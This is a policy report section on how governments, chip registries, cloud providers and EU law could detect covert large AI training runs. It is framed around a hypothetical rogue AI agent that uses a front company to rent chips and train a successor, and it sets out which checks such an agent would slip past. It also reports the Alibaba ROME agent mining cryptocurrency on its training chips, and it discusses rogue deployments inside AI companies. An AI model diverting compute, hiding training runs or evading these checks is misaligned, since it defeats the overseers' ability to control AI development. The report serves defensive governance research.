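### How much smuggling goes unnoticed

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the central estimate, those chips are enough for 200 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each. Epoch AI's statistics on Chinese owners leave out smuggled chips, so most of them were probably counted under "Other" until Epoch AI gave them their own category in April 2026.

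Researchers can count only discovered cases, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up the public allegations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false or exaggerated claims and undiscovered cases to get about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, but both have very wide margins of error.

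The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumed 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the public allegations are true, they cover a little over 40 percent of the middle estimate, but the figure could be under 20 percent or close to 100.

Other researchers have reached similar totals. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, though the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000.

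The known cases also vary widely in size. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips. This could mean that a few big operations do most of the smuggling, or that investigators mainly find the big ones. Reports of Chinese vendors who each sell dozens of chips a month suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. A purchase of 3,300 H100s would be larger than most cases on the list, but about one-fortieth the size of the biggest.

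Customs records can point to chip smuggling even when no one is caught. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap fits with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show who was involved, and it came to light after most of the trade had taken place. The $80 million of hardware for one 10²⁵ run would be 2.5 percent of the gap. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, examined individual records over six months and found a consistent pattern of chip movement. It considers its total almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the records explicitly mentioned.

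These figures probably overstate the chance of noticing a front company that bought chips for a covert run. Smugglers break export law, which gives the seller, the customs service and the FBI a reason to investigate. A company that buys and uses its chips in Texas needs no export licence and ships nothing across a border. Smugglers also tend to make repeated deals, and Epoch AI points out that catching one smuggler often exposes years of earlier deals, whereas a developer that needs a single cluster might buy only once.

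Smugglers also have advantages that a rogue agent might lack. The Supermicro scheme allegedly had help from senior people inside the seller, which the agent's front company might struggle to get. And smuggled chips end up in a country where American investigators can't follow them, unlike chips in Texas.

### Tracking chips instead of searching for buildings

Most evidence about chip purchases comes from records that companies keep for their own purposes. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should build a verification system around the chips themselves and rely less on finding secret data centres. They argue this partly because covert data centres may be hard to find and distributed training will let many small sites work as one. Chips are also closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would limit, and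 they come from a supply chain narrow enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that a tracking system works, in principle, as well for 100 chips as for 100,000, because it records each chip individually. A satellite search fails once a site is small enough to look ordinary. Thefts would matter more if a dangerous run needed only a few chips, but tracking does not stop working at any particular cluster size.

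A registry would list each chip's owner and location. Its main advantage is that it could combine records that are now separate. A server maker knows what it has sold to a company, but not what that company has bought from competitors or second-hand. With a registry, an official could notice that one owner had accumulated 3,300 H100s and ask to see them. The registry would have to cover resales as well as first sales, because companies don't always keep chips for long. Epoch AI assumes, for instance, that CoreWeave retired about half its 2022 chips during 2023.

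Someone also has to check that the entries are true. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart also describe a remote method in which a chip answers signals from servers at known places around the world. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the round trip is at most about 400 kilometres, so the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

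The method fails if someone extracts the secret digital key that the chip uses to sign its answers. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better tamper protection first. Location checks would have been very useful in the Supermicro case, because servers that were supposed to be in Southeast Asia could not have answered quickly enough from China. The checks would help much less against a front company whose chips stay in the city where it bought them.

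The strictest proposal for tracking chips is the agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues. Authorities would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. The agreement's limit outside monitored sites is 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware at 2025 prices.

Existing chips are the hardest part of any plan to register AI chips. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a registry that covered only new chips would include 60 percent of all AI computing capacity after one year and 84 percent after two. But the older chips would remain unregistered, and a hidden developer needs only a few thousand of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents already sold.

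By December 2026, governments had put into practice mainly the measures that deal with exports.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US licences for advanced chips going to China | Law since 2022, stricter since 2023 |
| US licences for shipments to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered businesses | Announced by the Commerce Department, according to EconoTimes |
| US government inspections after delivery | In use for selected shipments |
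| Nvidia's visits to customers with very large orders | In use, as company practice |
| Malaysian monitoring of every Nvidia shipment | Requested by the United States in 2025 |
| Tracking every new chip from the factory | Proposal, in six of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared |
| International registry of chip locations | Proposal, in seven of the eight |
| Remote location checks built into chips | Proposal by Scher and Thiergart, among others |

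Malaysia's trade minister said the country planned to tighten its rules in response to the American request (Fortune, 2025). The export measures all concern chips that cross a border, so they would produce few records of purchases inside the United States.

Even a complete registry would list chips by owner, and most of the world's chips belong to companies that rent them out or use them for many purposes. If a front company rented 3,300 H100s from Amazon, the registry would correctly list Amazon as their owner and show that they had not moved.

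## What cloud providers and other compute owners can see

Amazon would know far more about that front company than a registry would. It would have a signed contract, payment details and continuous readings from machines that it owns and can switch off. A provider knows how many chips each customer is renting at any moment, while a satellite analyst has to infer a cluster from its chillers. The provider could recognise a large run and stop it without a warrant or an inspector, but whether it would do so depends on what its staff have a reason to look at.

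### The case for providers as observers

Lennart Heim and several co-authors did the most to develop the idea that providers should watch for large training runs. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer checks for compute, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues more fully that providers should secure their machines, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers are doing, and cut off any that break the rules.

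Their main technical claim is that a provider can do most of this without reading a customer's data. Information it largely already has can show how much compute a customer has used and whether the work is training or inference.

Providers can easily measure how much compute a customer uses, because they charge by the GPU-hour. A customer that used 7 million H100-hours on a single training run, at 30 to 50 percent utilisation, performed between 0.75 and 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The margin is 25 percent either way, much narrower than for an estimate based on cooling equipment. Telling training from inference is harder, and a provider would have to combine several kinds of record to do it.

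| Record | What it shows about a run | Who normally looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and account | Name, address, who signed, sometimes a stated purpose | Sales and legal staff, for large deals |
| Payment | Who pays, and from which bank or card | Finance staff, mostly when a payment fails |
| Chips and layout | How many chips, and whether fast links join them | Staff who plan capacity |
| Duration | GPU-hours, and so the largest possible run | Billing software |
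| Network traffic | How much data moves between the chips and to the outside | Security software that searches for attacks |
| Hardware readings | Power, temperature and faults | Maintenance staff |

The chip layout a customer asks for is a strong clue to its purpose. A company running a finished model for users can spread the work over many small groups of chips, and an animation studio can render each frame separately. A customer that insists on 3,300 chips in one building, joined by the fastest available cabling, probably wants to train a large model. Some scientific simulations need the same arrangement, but few run for three months.

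Network traffic also helps a provider tell pretraining from serving users. A service with many users constantly exchanges data with addresses all over the internet, while in pretraining nearly all the data moves between the chips. At about four bytes per token, the training text for DeepSeek-V3 would have come to roughly 60 terabytes, or little more than one terabyte a day over 54 days. The finished weights fit in a file of about 0.7 terabytes, which an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer in about ten minutes, so a provider that waits until the weights are copied out will usually be too late.

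Faults would also bring the provider's staff into contact with the customer. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78 percent of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate, 3,300 chips would have about 140 interruptions in 90 days, roughly 110 of them involving hardware. Technicians would repair this customer's machines more than once a day, and they might well notice that a single failed chip stopped all the others.

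A provider also has few enough customers this large that it could phone each one and ask what it was doing. CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so at most about 260 customers could each have rented 3,300 of them at once. For the five largest owners together, the limit is about 4,300 customers, and the true number must be far lower because those companies use many of the chips themselves. A provider could not do this for runs of 10²³ FLOP, because they need only 33 chips and too many customers could rent that many.

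### What providers choose to look at

Cloud providers can find out what kind of work a customer is doing when they have a reason to, as their response to cryptocurrency mining shows. Google and Microsoft both forbid mining on their clouds without prior approval, partly because miners often use stolen accounts or leave their bills unpaid. Google also sells a security service that looks for mining software by scanning the memory of customers' virtual machines (shares of a physical computer that behave like separate computers) from outside. The service is meant to protect customers from intruders, and it runs only if they turn it on.

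Providers have no similar reason to search for pretraining, which is legal and profitable for them. Staff in several departments would each see part of the run, but they would be trying to sell capacity, fix faults or collect payment.

Contracts limit what a provider can inspect. Amazon's customer agreement, for example, commits the company not to access customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law. That content includes the training text and the model's weights, but Amazon still has to measure usage to charge for it. Some customers also rent whole physical servers and install all the software themselves, so the provider has no software of its own between the customer and the chip. It can still measure the server's power use and network traffic.

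Customers can hide more from the provider by using confidential computing, which recent Nvidia chips support. The hardware keeps data and code encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read them. Google's memory scan doesn't work on virtual machines protected this way, and Nvidia's chips turn off some of their internal performance counters in this mode. But the provider still knows how many chips the customer has, how they are connected and how long they have been running. Encryption wouldn't hide the roughly 7 million H100-hours that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use.

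Critics have raised several objections to giving providers this role, including one about trust. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models and would be monitoring customers who compete with them. Even usage figures could reveal how large a rival's next model will be. This is one reason Heim and his co-authors rely on non-confidential information. A provider could also keep such records but act on them only if a case met some agreed test.

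Hooker (2024) raises a different objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will single out the wrong models. This objection is more damaging to laws that treat compute as a measure of danger than to a search for covert runs, where the first task is to notice the run.

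In detecting covert runs, displacement is probably the bigger problem. If only the largest companies check their customers, a front company can rent from one of the dozens of smaller clouds, some in countries with no such rules. Heim and his co-authors accept that a customer-checking scheme would have to become international to work well. Smaller clouds are in one way better placed to notice a covert run, because a customer with 3,300 chips might be their largest, and the owner would probably know the customer's managers personally.

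### Why large reservations get more attention

Anyone with a credit card can rent a single AI chip within minutes. The 33 H100s needed for a run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $2,700 a day, an ordinary bill for a small software company. Software handles most sales of this kind, and it may check that the credit card works and that the account doesn't resemble known fraud. Large clouds also commonly limit how many advanced chips a new account can start. A customer who wants more has to request a higher limit, and someone may ask what the chips are for.

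A provider rarely has 3,300 linked chips free in one building, so to fill a reservation that large its staff have to find or build the capacity and turn away other customers. The rent for 90 days is about $24 million. If the customer stopped paying after a month, the provider would have to find another customer for an unusually large block at short notice, so its finance department has good reason to ask for accounts, a deposit or a guarantee. Its engineers will also want to discuss the network and storage. The customer would probably deal with a dozen or more people before it could use any of the chips.

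However, these people are mainly checking that the customer can pay. A well-funded front company may satisfy them more easily than an honest start-up without money. The checks are useful mostly because they create witnesses and documents, such as a name on a guarantee or a recording of a video call, that would help an investigator later.

The models that AISI tested failed identity checks, but a person acting as a front can present a genuine passport and attend a meeting. An ordinary credit check would not reveal who was giving that person instructions.

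### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, US export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, a position the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took in 2009 and again in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence.

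That changed on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose is to stop such companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on buying chips. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for artificial intelligence.)

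Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the meaning of "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwell chips. Over 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, this hardware could perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take about four months, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than a year.

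This limit is low by the standards of AI regulation. DeepSeek's cluster was nearly three times that size. Data centres networked to work as one are counted together.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The licence requirement depends on what a company knows, but under US export rules "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts doesn't exempt a company. If a data centre begins to provide significant compute to a restricted company after the chips arrive, the Bureau requires the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get a licence.

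Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. The rule is open to comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider raising the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as issues.

The rule requires only limited reporting. The Bureau learns about a particular customer from a licence application only if the provider or its supplier has already recognised that customer as restricted. The new licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil carry a separate reporting duty. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from these licences, but their suppliers have to file reports. The reports cover where the chips go and which company receives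 them, so they would give little information about who later rents the machines.

Sellers already had related duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded them in May that, since November 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence to receive these chips, even if the company itself is outside China. According to an article on Mondaq, sellers must therefore establish where a customer is headquartered and who its ultimate parent is before shipping. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes a licence to sell certain chips to China conditional on the recipient running "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users.

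AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Malaysia is considering a law that would let the government monitor what data centres do, including how they use high-performance chips. If the law covered every customer, it could be more useful for finding a covert run than a rule about ownership.

### Broader checks that governments did not adopt

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for all foreign customers of American cloud providers. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Industry groups objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers would move to providers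 outside the United States.

The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. It rested on two presidential orders. A January 2021 order concerned foreign hackers who used American servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reports on training, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Even if the proposal had taken effect, the reports on training would have covered very few runs. The 2023 order set two provisional thresholds, and a run had to meet both: 10²⁶ FLOP of total compute and a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That speed takes about 100,000 H100s. A customer that used 33,000 H100s for a little over 90 days would have met the compute threshold but not the speed threshold.

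California nearly adopted a rule for domestic customers as well. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required the operators of very large clusters to identify any customer that rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. They would also have had to ask about the customer's business purpose, assess whether it planned to train such a model, and be able to shut the machines down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

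| Measure | Customers it covers | Size at which it applies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote access rule | Companies with headquarters or a parent in a restricted country, using data centres abroad | About 760 H100s | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| US identity checks for cloud customers | All foreign customers of US providers | Any size for identity, 10²⁶ FLOP for reports on training | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never completed |
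| California Senate Bill 1047 | All customers of very large clusters | Enough compute for a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |

### A front with no link to a restricted country

A company registered in Delaware, with an American director and no foreign shareholders, could rent 3,300 H100s in Texas without falling under the remote access rule, because nothing is exported and the company has no parent in a restricted country. The 2024 proposal would not have required an identity check either, since the company isn't foreign. Only the California bill addressed the relevant issue, how the customer intends to use the machines, but it would not have covered a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a tenth of its threshold.

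If the same company rented compute in Malaysia, the November rule might help indirectly, because a provider can't tell which of its large customers have a Chinese parent without examining the ownership of all of them. A three-month-old company with no trading history and unexplained funding would look worrying, and a cautious provider might refuse to serve it. But if the documents led to an American citizen who said he owned the company, the provider could conclude that it had no Chinese parent, which is what the rule requires it to check.

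Rules about ownership have a basic limit because they depend on the hidden principal being a company or person in some country, with a legal connection to the customer that an investigator can find. A rogue agent has no nationality and can't own shares. It would control the company through messages and payments, which a shareholder register doesn't record. A general duty to ask large customers their purpose and check the answer against how they use the machines would be more relevant. If it applied at 3,300 chips, it would affect few customers.

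### Stolen accounts and unpaid bills

Criminals have been stealing cloud capacity for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, and these thefts show how owners usually discover unauthorized use.

Google's *Threat Horizons* report of November 2021 examined 50 recently compromised Google Cloud accounts and found that intruders had used 86 percent of them for cryptocurrency mining. In 58 percent of cases, they downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. A person could hardly respond in that time, so early detection has to be automatic. Without it, victims often learn of the theft from a bill. Microsoft's *Cryptojacking* (2023) reports organisations incurring more than $300,000 in compute fees from such attacks.

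At the September 2026 median price for an H100, $300,000 pays for about 88,000 GPU-hours, or 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is just over 1 percent of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. The full run would add about $8 million a month to the victim's bill for three months. Few organisations would fail to notice that, and those that might are mostly the giant technology companies, which have the best security. Unlike a cryptocurrency miner, an intruder training a model would also need thousands of closely connected chips in one place.

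US prosecutors charged Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, with defrauding two cloud providers of $3.5 million of computing between January and August 2021. He used invented company affiliations to open many accounts and persuaded the providers to raise his limits and defer billing. The providers noticed his unusual usage and unpaid balances and asked about them, but he deflected their questions. Police arrested him in April 2024, and he later pleaded guilty.

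The same sum would buy about a million H100-hours today, enough for 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a seventh of the compute needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, and nearly half of what DeepSeek-V3 used. The comparison is rough because Parks used older machines spread over many accounts and could not have trained a large model on them. Still, two of the world's most experienced providers doubted him, questioned him, and kept losing money. A front company that paid its bills would have given them one less reason to be suspicious.

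Police can be slow even when a provider reports a crime. In January 2023 a cloud company gave Europol, the European Union's police agency, information about compromised accounts. A year later Ukrainian police arrested a man suspected of using such accounts to create more than a million virtual machines and mine over $2 million of cryptocurrency. A provider can close an account at once, without waiting for an arrest, but the person behind it can then open another.

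### The ROME agent at Alibaba

In at least one reported case, an AI agent diverted chips without a human telling it to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the case. The researchers were training an agent called ROME by having it attempt tasks with software tools and rewarding success. Early one morning, the firewall on Alibaba's cloud raised a burst of alerts about traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

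The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts came back at irregular intervals over several runs. They compared the alert times with records of the agent's actions and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with the agent using tools and running code. In one instance the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer. It had also used some of the chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, though none of the tasks called for this.

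The alerts quickly led the team to notice the activity. Tracing it to the agent took longer because the obvious suspects were human, and the team succeeded only because it had kept detailed records of the agent's actions. The paper gives no figure for the compute diverted. ROME was a fairly small model in training, and it used chips the team had already assigned to it, so this was very different from an attempt to assemble a cluster. The case is better evidence about detection than about what agents want, since Alibaba's account of the incident is the only one.

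An unusual outside connection has also exposed human insiders. In 2018 Russian authorities arrested engineers at a nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov who had tried to mine bitcoin on its supercomputer. The machine was supposed to stay off the internet, and the laboratory's security staff received an alert when the engineers tried to connect it. Mining needs regular contact with other computers, so it is easier to notice than a training run whose data is already inside the building.

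### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

AI companies are the compute owners most at risk, because they have the chips, the training software and agents that already use both every day. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined possible rogue deployments, in which agents run inside such a company without its knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them robust enough to survive a determined investigation.

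A 90-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need far more chips than running a few hidden copies of a finished model. But it would have used only about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, too little to notice on a company-wide chart of chip use.

More detailed records would probably reveal a covert run. AI companies are short of chips, and their scheduling software assigns each group of machines to a particular team and job. Researchers waiting for capacity have a strong incentive to find out who is using it. A hidden run would need a false entry in the schedule that withstood their questions for three months, and it would stop every day or two for hardware repairs. It might never trigger firewall alerts like those at Alibaba, because a run that used the company's own text and stayed on its internal network would have little need to connect to outside systems. An investigator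 would do better to start with the schedule and ask each team to confirm the jobs listed under its name.

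## What the law requires developers to report

Besides relying on satellite analysts, utilities or cloud providers to notice large training runs, governments can require developers to report them. The European Union does this through its AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to anyone who offers AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Unlike a satellite image or an electricity meter, a report can identify the developer and the size of the run, possibly before training starts, but only if the developer submits it.

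### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only an indicator, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but they do not have to tell the Commission that they have passed 10²³ FLOP.

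The second threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law classes such a model as having "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders.

*Article 52*, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, also requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

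In the 10²⁵ total, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including pretraining, later training stages, and generating artificial training text that the developer keeps private. It excludes safety tests and experiments that only informed the developer's staff.

Developers have to set aside chips for a large run before it begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start pretraining. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they must track the compute they actually use and notify the Commission if they find that the model will pass the threshold.

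### An estimate by the Commission's method

The Commission accepts estimates based either on the hardware and the duration or on the size of the model and the amount of text. Suppose the hypothetical company with 4,000 chips in a warehouse uses H100s and plans to sell its model in Europe. Its ten-week run lasts 6.05 million seconds. With 40 percent utilisation, the hardware method gives:

4,000 chips × 6.05 million seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

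The other method gives the same answer if the company plans to train a model with 110 billion parameters on 14.5 trillion tokens, because 6 × 110 billion × 14.5 trillion is also about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 4 percent below the threshold, so the company would not have to notify anyone. If it expected 45 percent utilisation over the same ten weeks, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would have to give notice.

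The Commission allows for a 30 percent error in estimates of training compute. A developer acting in good faith could therefore estimate just under 10²⁵ FLOP, send no notice, and end up using nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵.

The deadline could also allow a company to report a run after it has ended. At 45 percent utilisation, the run would pass the threshold on day 65 of 70. A company that expected this from the start would have to send its notice by the end of the second week, but one that realised only on day 65 would have until day 79 at the latest, nine days after the run ended.

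The notice can be short. The Commission asks in particular for the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it. The guidelines don't ask for the data centre's address or the name of the company that owns the machines, so even if every honest developer sent a notice, an official could not use the notices to rule out data centres where declared training runs took place.

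### What the threshold would miss

The Commission would learn of a covert training run only if the developer sent the required notice. No instrument measures a model's training compute from outside, and the Commission has no independent list of training runs, so it can't tell when a notice is missing.

Test scores would be little help even if the model were public. Estimates of training compute based on them are so rough that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could easily appear to be below the threshold.

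Some capable models also use too little training compute to require a notice. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that training compute may soon be a poor proxy for risk as developers get better results from smaller, specialised models. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and can change the threshold.

The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is now low compared with the largest training runs. GPT-6 Astra took about 90 times as much compute. A developer just above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it is not among the most advanced. That argument might well succeed, since the Commission expects the meaning of "most advanced" to change as models improve. The developer has to notify the Commission whether or not the argument succeeds.

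### Who must report when nobody owns the model

The "provider" has the duty to notify. *Article 52* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a definition of the term beside the text of the law: a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and go to court. An AI agent is neither. A lawyer might argue that it is an "other body", but that phrase ends a list of people and human institutions, so it probably means another institution.

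The front company is more likely to count as the provider. The Commission regards a company as the provider if it has someone else develop a model and then puts that model on the market. This would cover a front that released the agent's model under its own name. A front that only signed the lease and paid the electricity bill would not have put anything on the market, and might not know that a model existed.

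If the laboratory that built the agent has put the agent's original model on the market, it is that model's provider. It is less clearly the provider of a second model that it neither ordered nor possesses. The Commission suggests that when someone modifies an existing model, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who is responsible for the change. Applied to a new model, the same test would point to the laboratory if the agent had trained the model on the laboratory's machines and left the weights there. If the agent had escaped and kept the weights elsewhere, the test might not point to any legal person.

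Continuing to train an existing model raises the same problem. The Commission usually treats whoever modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original model poses systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission, but this duty still depends on a person or organisation being the provider.

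The Commission counts uploading a model to a public website, where people in the EU can download it, as placing the model on the market. It treats the uploader as the provider, not the company that runs the website. If a rogue agent trained a model and uploaded it under an invented identity, the law would clearly cover the model, but the Commission would have nobody to hold responsible. Foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU before they release a model, but an agent would probably ignore that duty. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this.

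### Models that nobody releases

A covert developer may never offer its model to anyone, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

Several parts of the EU AI Act suggest that developers' duties don't apply before a model is released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the duties apply once a model is on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis by Zhang Ying, calls this a structural gap, because the law was designed for finished products and some of the most worrying models are still in testing.

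Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues instead that companies can't assume a model is exempt just because it stays in-house. She considers this especially important if AI systems begin to build their own successors, since that would often happen inside a company.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) identifies two ways the Act could cover such models. One relies on a broad reading of "placing on the market". Another EU law defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business, so a company that gave its European staff access to a model might count as placing it on the market. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the phrase.

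Pistillo finds the other argument more persuasive. Companies rarely use a bare model internally and instead build it into a system with software tools and permissions. Using one's own system in the EU can count as "putting into service", and under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market if it is inside a system that its provider has put into service. He concludes that the Act could exempt research and testing before a system's first internal use but cover the internal use itself, except where the system exists solely for scientific research.

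The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes models used only for internal processes that meet neither condition.

The argument that the Act covers an unreleased model looks fairly strong when an AI company uses the model to write software it sells in Europe. It looks much weaker when a rogue agent trains a successor in Texas and uses it only to run more copies of itself. The agent would have no customers and no staff in the EU. The rule about estimating compute before training wouldn't change this, because it applies only to developers whose models the Act already covers. The agent's run might therefore go unreported without anyone breaking EU law.

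The guidelines are not binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A current investigation may provide the first test. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Lawyers say the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research.

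### What the AI Office can do without a report

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out its four main powers:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
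| 93 | Order a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a provider for false, incomplete or misleading answers. These powers are useful against a company the AI Office has already identified, but they do not include searching buildings for undeclared clusters or going through utilities' customer records.

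Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Cornelißen, they went to more than 30 providers, mainly those not yet in informal contact with the Office. The subjects included security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Answers to such questions could reveal that a company had failed to report a run, but only if the Office already knew about the company and could send it the questions.

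The Office also has few people. The unit that evaluates models has 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They might be able to keep up with a few dozen known developers, but they could not investigate every company that has a few thousand chips.

Tips from the public are a more likely way for the Office to hear about a hidden run. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, describes three channels the Office has opened. Anyone can file a complaint about a suspected breach. Companies that build products on a model can report its provider. People who work with a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool in confidence. A contractor at the warehouse could tip off the Office this way, but would have to realise that the chips were training a large model and that somebody should have reported the run.

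If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported, it can designate the model as such without waiting for a notice. It can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if the model's abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such a designation by sending the Commission an alert. These powers help with models that are already in use or under discussion, but neither the Commission nor the panel can assess a model that nobody outside the developer has seen.

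### American and Chinese rules

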